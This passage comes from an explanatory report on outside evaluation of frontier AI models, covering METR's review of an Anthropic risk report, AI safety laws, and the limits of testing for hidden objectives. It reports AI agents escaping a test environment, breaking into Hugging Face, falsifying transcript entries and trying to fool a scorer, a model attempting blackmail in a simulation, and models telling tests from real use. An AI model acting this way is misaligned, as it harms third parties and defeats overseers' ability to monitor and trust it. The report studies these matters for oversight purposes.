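| AI research gives early warning for other fields | Very little, because METR lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity | Probably right, but Anthropic should argue for it |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | The argument itself | Uncertain |
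| No participant believed the model met the threshold | Correspondence about the five follow-ups | Inaccurate, because one person never answered directly |
| The five had misread the threshold or thought again | Anthropic's summaries of the conversations | No reason to suspect strong pressure |
| Internal monitoring results, as summarised in the report | Some results, sent by Anthropic | Generally consistent with what Anthropic sent |

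METR took the last two statements largely on trust. It compared the public report with what Anthropic told it in private, but didn't have the conversations or the full monitoring records to compare with either. This kind of check can reveal contradictions between a company's accounts, as the miscounted answer shows, but it is much less likely to reveal a false claim that the company repeats in both.

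METR ultimately agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this and said it would likely have disagreed on that evidence alone. Its own test results persuaded it, as did the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Both kinds of evidence came after Anthropic had released the model. METR's agreement is therefore decent evidence that the risk was very low, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for saying so in February.

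The review also has two versions. In the original, METR counted the misreported survey answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the mistake and recorded no problems of that kind. METR recommends the original to readers. Anyone who sees only the later verdict has to read the appendix to learn the first one.

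### Two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. Wijk and Cotra are on the staff of METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

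| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From early May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the material from 7 July onwards |
| Records | Its own systems, staff and training runs, and information from Hugging Face | A copy of 1.2 million message-board entries, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Why the agents attacked | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer |
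| Falsified records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all on a small scale |
| OpenAI's own response | Some early signals could have led it to act sooner | Outside the agreed scope |

The accounts differ most on motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and this version had been in the press since July. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

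OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the graders, so the accounts overlap. But the investigators' version is more convincing, because agents that can already produce the answers have little reason to steal them. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, since a company that blames stolen answers might only store its answers more safely, which would do little about agents that are trying to deceive whoever checks their work.

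The two statements about falsified records may both be true. The investigators' 7% would be about 90 transcripts, and they describe the falsified entries as small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI's statement concerns the logs that its graders and monitors see, which may not be the records the investigators examined. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's statement would not learn that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of a transcript.

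The only account of OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI itself. It writes that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test that were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated again, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise its significance at that time. OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

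Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine any of this, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Probably the most reassuring figure in OpenAI's report is also self-reported. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they run with the instructions and software its customers use. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so their own report, released the same day, was not a check on it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions given to the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap, reporting that the instructions made clear that agents should use only one specified method.

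Within their scope, the investigators checked some of what OpenAI gave them. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. (If all 100 had matched, the formula for clean trials would put the missing share below about 3%.) They had to accept other claims from OpenAI. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. OpenAI also estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that agents had passed through the same service. This was consistent with what the investigators knew, but they didn't examine it carefully. They couldn't query the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was also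 unavailable to its own researchers.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too much for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked samples by hand. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators overlooked for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it lied to them.

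### Money, access and permission to publish

METR took no money from OpenAI for the investigation, in line with its standard policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. The analysis would have been impossible without this access, so its depth depended on how much free use OpenAI was willing to give.

An evaluator that refuses payment still has a conflict of interest, because it depends on developers for access. METR could do the work described here because a developer agreed to give it access, and a developer that regrets the experience can decline next time. Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings, and nothing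 in the report gives a particular reason to doubt them.

A company may also not ask for an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), where he urged the Trust to request one next time.

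The party that grants access also has a say in what evaluators investigate. METR had earlier published a list of questions for investigating incidents of this kind. Three of them were missing from the agreement with OpenAI: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI asked to add the question of whether the test itself had contributed. This is reasonable, since many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, but the answer could take some of the blame off OpenAI.

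Companies can also control how the results of outside tests are published. The Future of Life Institute describes two arrangements. In one, evaluators publish their own findings after the company has reviewed the text, and the company may redact parts of it. In the other, the company publishes its own summary of the findings, so readers get a self-reported account of an outside test.

METR's recent agreements were of the first kind, but with conditions. For the risk report, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the arrangement was still a pilot, could also veto publication, but it did neither. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

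OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on the intrusion. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty such quotations to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, and edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. To let readers judge the effect, they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. This statement is useful, but readers have to trust the people who signed it.

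Time limits can unintentionally distort findings. OpenAI and the investigators first planned two days on site. The investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit provided a much broader set of 1,196 transcripts. They revised their report substantially each time. Until the third visit, they thought the name of one of the leading agents referred to a phase of a project. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published that mistake, and perhaps others.

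People also move between developers and evaluators. Brundage, lead author of the 2026 proposal for outside audits, previously worked at OpenAI. Someone with that background knows where to look and which answers to distrust, but may also have friends at the company or hope to work there again. Evaluators also overlap with one another. METR's version of the intrusion report describes Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, as contracting with METR. "METR and Redwood" therefore refers to one team of three people, and its report should count as one confirmation, not two.

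NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators as working without uniform rules and in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. The evaluators in these cases seem to have handled that relationship honestly, and much of what is known about the terms they accepted comes from their own disclosures. A less scrupulous evaluator could accept the same terms without disclosing them.

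### What companies do with the findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies act on outside evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that could amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

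The study then applied criteria for significant risk, fixed in advance, which 179 findings met. For each of these, it looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. The study found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. It found some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of these involved binding action.

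The 86% may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because it includes any they acted on without saying so. If a consultant reported that a calendar invitation can take over the email agent, and the vendor fixed the fault in its next version without mentioning her, the study would count this as no response. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share they neglected would be 43%. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, which is part of the study's criticism. A company that fixes a problem could show this with little effort by naming the finding in its release notes.

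Gaps in the sample could bias the figure in either direction. If an evaluator reports a fault privately and the developer repairs it before release, the finding may never appear in a public report, and the company gets no credit. If a company uses a veto or never gives the evaluator access, there is no finding to count. Even when a response is documented, somebody would have to test the system again to show that the repair worked.

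Casper and his co-authors compare this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies could respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms modelled on those sectors for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

### When the outside test fails

Outside evaluators make mistakes too, and in tests of hacking ability a mistake can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests involved Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), an outside evaluator that specialises in simulated network attacks, but its involvement did not prevent the error, whoever made it.

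A misconfigured test is also poor evidence. If a model is supposed to face a simulated network but can reach the internet, its score reflects a situation nobody meant to measure. Only people with the logs can discover this, so an outside test needs checking as much as a developer's does. In a given case, an outside evaluator's result may not correct the developer's.

Even a well-run test may not reveal much about real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who led the work on evaluation records described earlier, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation.

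### How much access is enough?

The best argument for deeper access is that evaluators have used it to do things an outsider with an ordinary customer account could not have done. METR discovered the miscounted survey answer through private correspondence. Wijk and colleagues could explain the attack on Hugging Face because they had the agents' raw reasoning, and they corrected their own errors because OpenAI gave them more of it.

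Developers accept part of the argument for outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members build the most capable models, says that "where appropriate", outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as a source of additional evidence. Developers' main reasons for limiting access are security, trade secrets and delay.

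Security is a good reason to restrict access to a model's weights, but not to withhold the answers to a staff survey. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and each additional person or computer with access increases the risk of theft. Trade secrets are also a real concern, but confidentiality agreements already cover much of it. METR signed one with Anthropic and published its review without redactions.

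Delay is a harder problem. METR's review took over seven weeks from the first documents to the final text, and appeared on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly doesn't cover. Having to wait for every such review would make developers release models much later, but if they don't wait, the public may get a careful assessment of a model that is no longer the most concerning one. Evaluators could partly address this by following a model while the company is still developing it.

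Some of the conflict over secrets may have a technical solution. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator has secrets as well. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the model on them, deliberately or not, and later results will be unreliable. A good arrangement would let the evaluator's tests run on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. This would suit tests better than investigations, in which the evaluator has to read the developer's material.

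Other proposals aim to make evaluators less dependent on developers. With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control would choose the evaluator. This would help most with commercial evaluators, such as a consultant who hopes the email vendor will hire her again. It would have changed little for the intrusion report, because METR wasn't charging OpenAI but still worried about being invited back. To address that problem, the body that chooses the evaluator would also need the power to make developers give the evaluator access.

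An accreditation body would check evaluators' competence, procedures and ties to developers before they could offer their services. After the incidents in Irregular's tests, checking how evaluators isolate dangerous experiments seems worthwhile. But accreditation can also make a weak review look authoritative. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

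The proposal that has advanced furthest is to embed evaluators, giving outsiders a place inside the company and access to its internal systems. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators can see decisions as the company makes them and ask for the original records, so they depend less on material the company selects for them. But they see the company's staff every day and may come to share their assumptions, and the company can end the arrangement.

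Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure the results of such access are useful. The cases above suggest that the contract should let the evaluator choose which records to examine, say publicly when the company refuses a request, and publish everything except specified secrets. It should also give her time to come back with more questions. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

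At the end of September 2026, executives of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document at the White House pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and a company that finds one evaluator's terms too demanding can still look for another.

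## Can the safety claims that laws ask for be verified?

A developer can back out of a voluntary outside evaluation, so some legislatures have started to require safety evidence by law. Most of these laws let the developer report on itself. Illinois will also require an outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer complies with its obligations, which is easier to establish than whether its model is safe.

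### What each law requires

The EU AI Act's Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. These companies must evaluate their models themselves with standardised, up-to-date methods, and must deliberately attack the models and document the results. They must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the article doesn't mention outside evaluators.

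Under the EU AI Act, a provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither must satisfy the European Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The relevant part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is its Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* names in its list of duties. A provider that adopts the chapter also takes on its commitments, so how much outside checking it undergoes depends on more than Article 55.

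California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), most duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could apparently meet this last requirement by stating that no third-party evaluators were involved.

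The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

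Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum for these commitments. A company could say that it does almost nothing about the risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. It would at least have to publish a justification for the change within 30 days, and breaking a commitment still in its framework can cost up to $1 million per violation. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required annual independent audits from 2026.

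New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same basic template as California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the main way Illinois goes further. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

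California has since passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It expressly does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, which may give developers some reason to get audited voluntarily. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling certain audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

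The federal government has only the voluntary pledge mentioned earlier, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| Instrument | Date of effect | Evidence, and who supplies it | Must an outsider check it? |
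|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | The provider's evaluations, adversarial tests, risk assessments and incident reports | Not under the article itself; the Commission assesses providers that follow neither a code nor a standard |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The developer's framework, summaries of its risk assessments, and incident reports | No, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
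| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | The developer's disclosures, on much the same template | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | The developer's disclosures, on much the same template, and an auditor's report | Yes, compliance every year |
| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Qualifications and methods, from organisations that want state designation | No |
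| California AB 1405 | Register due by 1 January 2029 | Information about auditors, and their signed audit reports | It regulates auditors and doesn't order audits |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Companies' pledges on internal controls and outside auditors | Pledged, but not legally enforceable |

### Auditing compliance

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the verification is narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft.

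An auditor with access to a company's records can check much of the company's compliance with its safety framework. If the framework promises that a separate team will test every model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, the auditor can look up who ran the tests and when. But the auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the tests were so easy that they revealed nothing.

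SB 53 also focuses on the developer's conduct. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tests a model carefully, reports that the risk is low and turns out to be wrong may not have broken any rule. This seems fair to the developer, but it means that compliance doesn't guarantee that the statement is true.

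An audit also needs consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The article also reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a US House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

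### Fragile assurance

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments have begun to rely on claims that testing can't verify. Their examples are that a model has no hidden objectives, that it shows no early signs of escaping control, and that its dangerous abilities stay within bounds. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim.

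If the email vendor keeps its 400 attacks secret, its claim that none succeeded is fragile because nobody else can check it. Publishing the attacks and giving outsiders access to the agent would solve that problem. The claim that the agent is secure would still be fragile, because 400 failed attacks don't support such a broad conclusion, however many people repeat them. Seth and Sankarapu stress that a fragile claim may be true and useful. They object to people treating it as better supported than it is.

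To find out how common the problem is, they examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They borrowed a five-level scale of access from earlier work on AI audits:

- Behavioural: evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs.
- Outside-the-box: they also get documents, such as system cards and summaries of the training data.
- Grey-box: they can see some internal signals or logs, usually under a confidentiality agreement or inside a secure computing environment.
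- White-box: they get the full weights, the training data and access to the training process.
- State-embedded: a government body inspects the system using legal powers, as in China.

For each instrument, Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that its accepted evidence requires with the access that independent evaluators have. They based evaluators' access on what organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. They rated an instrument green if evaluators have enough access, amber if they don't but a feasible access agreement could close the gap, and red if nobody yet provides the necessary access at scale.

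Three of the 21 rows in their table are red: SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047, and a group of EU AI Act articles that includes the rules on human oversight. (The paper's text counts four, apparently because it lists SB 1047 twice.) Sixteen rows are amber, including Article 55 and the Code of Practice. No instrument is fully green, though Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is partly green and partly amber. A UN resolution has no colour.

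### How much the coding shows

The colours depend heavily on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. They code SB 53 and Article 55 at the same level of access, behavioural plus documents, so the definition of the colours can't explain why SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. According to their explanation of the SB 53 row, they chose red because the accepted evidence couldn't rule out hidden objectives, but the evidence that Article 55 accepts can't rule them out either.

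They checked only four of the 21 rows against the text of the law or guideline and used secondary sources for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, but they still write that it has no civil penalties, when it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This error doesn't affect the access coding, but it weakens their claim that California kept the safety claims and "dropped the teeth".

They also tested whether their main result would hold if others coded the debatable rows differently. When they turned five amber rows green for claims about specific, testable behaviour, 17 of the 21 instruments still fell short on at least one type of claim. But the coding adds little independent support to the argument about hidden traits, because if no amount of testing can verify the absence of a hidden objective, any instrument that they read as requiring such a claim will fall short.

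It is also debatable whether the laws ask for this at all. The words "hidden objective" don't appear in SB 53. Seth and Sankarapu derive the requirement from an "implicit technical assumption" that a developer must be able to characterise catastrophic risk for its report to mean anything. They grant that many of the instruments deliberately require a sound process because complete verification is impossible.

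Their reading still has some basis in the text. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and the framework has to cover the risk that a model gets around oversight when the developer uses it internally. A developer could call this risk low because the model wouldn't try, because it couldn't, or because other safeguards would stop it. Only the claim that it wouldn't try depends directly on the model's objectives.

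### Why a clean record can't prove absence

A hidden objective is an example of a latent property, a trait inside a model that may not show in its behaviour under test. Suppose two email agents handle every test message correctly, so their test records are identical. One has a hidden objective to pass its customers' secrets to outsiders, but it detects when engineers are testing it and behaves well until they stop. The other has no such objective. Someone who has only the records can't tell which agent produced which, so they can't use the records to prove that an agent lacks the objective.

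This can happen even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. If the trait appears only in response to something that never occurs in the tests, such as a message about a particular company, the test record will be just as clean.

The value of testing then depends on how well the trait stays hidden. As with the rare flaws discussed earlier, 400 clean tests are strong evidence against a trait that would appear in one test in 100, but very weak evidence against one that would appear in one in 10,000. An agent that recognises every test would pass all 400 as reliably as an agent with no hidden objective. An evaluator who started out thinking there was a 10% chance of a hidden objective should therefore still think so afterwards, and another 4,000 tests wouldn't change that.

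The same 400 clean tests can therefore be excellent evidence or worthless, and the results don't show which. The evaluator needs separate evidence about whether the model can tell tests from real use. There is some reason to worry that models can. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in *Agentic misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) in which models from several developers distinguished tests from real deployment, and blackmailed people or leaked information when the models' goals conflicted with a company's.

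Testing can still prove that a trait is present. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a simulation in which the model had access to a company's email, learned that the company was about to replace it and that an executive was having an affair, and then attempted blackmail. One such result refutes the claim that a model never does this. Good behavior in the simulation would not have shown that the model wouldn't attempt blackmail elsewhere.

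### Which claims the argument reaches

Many safety claims don't concern latent properties. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often enough for claims that break down into specific, measurable parts, such as whether a model's answers differ between demographic groups or how well it performs on a stated type of corrupted input. They rate Singapore's AI Verify highest because its claims are mostly of this kind. The email vendor's claim would also be of this kind if it specified one harmful action, one version of the agent and one set of conditions.

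An agent that recognises tests could also handle even a specific action, such as forwarding mail, differently once customers start using it. But a customer can watch for forwarded mail and discover that the claim is false. A hidden objective may produce no visible sign until the agent acts on it.

Aviation and medicine also rely on tests and structured safety arguments without demanding proof of absence, and critics could raise this as an objection. Seth and Sankarapu respond that engineers know comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits how they can behave. A more basic difference is that an AI model may perform better when it detects that it is being tested, which an aircraft part can't do.

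They would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught models with hidden objectives before release by testing only the models' behaviour. They would also change their minds if evidence from inside models turned out to work no better than good behavioural tests, or if oversight bodies routinely accepted evidence about a developer's process as enough to establish that there is no catastrophic risk. The last condition is odd, because an oversight body can accept inadequate evidence.

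### Looking inside the model

If a model can keep a trait from showing in its outputs, evaluators might still find it in the model's internal computation. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept, such as deception, in those numbers.

*Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones in realistic situations where a model had something to conceal. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes achieved an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random deceptive response a higher deception score than a random honest one. When the researchers set the probes to flag 1% of honest responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive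 ones.

This result is impressive, but the probe would still produce many false alarms where deception is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive and a company checks 100,000. The probe catches at least 95 of the 100 deceptive responses but also flags 999 honest ones, so about nine in ten alarms are false. A probe also has to be trained on labelled examples. There are none for an objective that nobody has thought of, and the patterns in known cases of deception may not carry over to it.

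In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind auditing experiment that came closer to what an outside evaluator would have to do. Teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu's summary, the teams with tools for studying the model's internals did materially better than a team without access to the data.

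The comparison doesn't show how much those tools helped, because the teams also differed in their access to data. The successful teams had unusually favourable conditions, including access to the model's weights and activations, which evaluators working under current laws don't have. The result also concerns a planted objective, so it can't show how often the same methods would miss one that nobody had planted.

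Such experiments could still help estimate how often a hidden trait would escape notice, which a clean behavioural test does not show. Suppose an audit method finds 80% of planted objectives and never raises a false alarm. An evaluator who initially saw a 10% chance that a model had a hidden objective could lower that to about 2% after a clean audit. This assumes that natural objectives are as easy to find as planted ones, and no one can yet be confident that they are. Researchers have started to build collections of models with known hidden behaviours, such as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), to test audit methods.

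The methods also have technical problems. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so one part of it may respond to several unrelated concepts. A probe can then find a pattern that correlates with deception but does not help cause it. Some researchers hoped to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders, but several studies found that these did worse than simple probes, and one found that they did no better than random baselines. A developer could also train a model, deliberately or not, to produce the internal patterns that evaluators look for.

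Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial in which the developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence, which must agree:

- A probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples that the developer hasn't seen.
- The developer must identify components that, when disabled, clearly change the behaviour.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the relevant structure appeared during that training.

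An outsider would reproduce all three inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights hidden, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. The first two seem feasible today for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), although disabling components is practical only on a smaller scale. Running the largest models in secure environments is still prohibitively expensive, and developers may refuse to share the version of a model from before safety training.

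A larger problem is that the trial accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing detailed help with a biological weapon. These are claims about specified behaviour, which the paper treats as the easier kind. Verifying them would give useful experience, but it wouldn't show that anyone can verify the absence of a hidden objective.

### Looking at how the model was trained

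Training records could show where a hidden objective might have come from. If a developer rewarded a model whenever an automatic scorer approved its work, and the scorer was easy to fool, an evaluator has a specific reason to look for a tendency to fool scorers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how a scorer worked, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced that behaviour.

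Training records that show no problems are weaker evidence than records that show alarming ones. They show what the developer rewarded, but the model may have learned something else that earned the same rewards. For example, a model rewarded for honest answers may have learned to be honest or to say what the graders believe. Its reward records would look the same in either case unless the graders were sometimes wrong.

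Evaluators would also need to know that the records were complete. Only the top two of the proposed audit levels described earlier are meant to detect undisclosed training runs, and neither is available yet.

### Watching the model in use

Monitoring models in use makes a tendency to misbehave harder to hide, because a model that behaves well only during tests will eventually misbehave while it is monitored. If it never misbehaves in use, the hidden tendency does no harm.

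SB 53 also covers what models do outside tests. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes a model using deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Outsiders will learn little directly from these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. A report also depends on the developer noticing and understanding the incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and staff decided the test could continue.

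A more basic limit of monitoring is that it detects a trait only after the model has acted on it. This is tolerable if the email agent's first offence is to forward one invoice, but much less so for catastrophic risk, where the first incident could be the one the law was meant to prevent. Months of good behaviour are also weak evidence that a model lacks a trait it would act on only when a rare opportunity arises.

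### Limiting what the system can do

A developer can restrict what a model can do instead of depending on its intentions. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that the risk is acceptable even if the model is trying to cause harm, because the rules and safeguards around it would prevent that harm. The email agent's approved-address list, which ordinary software enforces, is a small example.

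Seth and Sankarapu reply that laws often require evidence about the model itself rather than about restrictions on it, and give SB 53's assessment of catastrophic capability as an example. This isn't convincing for SB 53 as a whole, because the law also requires developers to describe the measures they take to reduce catastrophic risk and how they judge whether those measures are adequate. Evidence that a restriction works is directly relevant to that requirement, and an outsider can test the restriction by trying to get past it with the model's full cooperation.

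The evidence applies only while the restrictions are in place and working. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Customers may also give an agent more permissions than the developer tested, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The restrictions can also make agents less useful. For example, an email agent that can write only to approved addresses can't answer a new customer.

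Someone therefore has to keep attacking the restrictions as models become more capable. If Illinois' auditors check only whether the developer follows its own framework, they will look for such attacks only if the developer has promised to carry them out.

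## What does a certificate attest?

The email vendor is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate is genuine, but like an Illinois compliance audit, it attests to the company's conduct rather than the agent's.

### What the examiner looks at

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation decides which activities and sites the system covers, and the certificate states that scope. Auditors read the documents, interview staff and check samples of the records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

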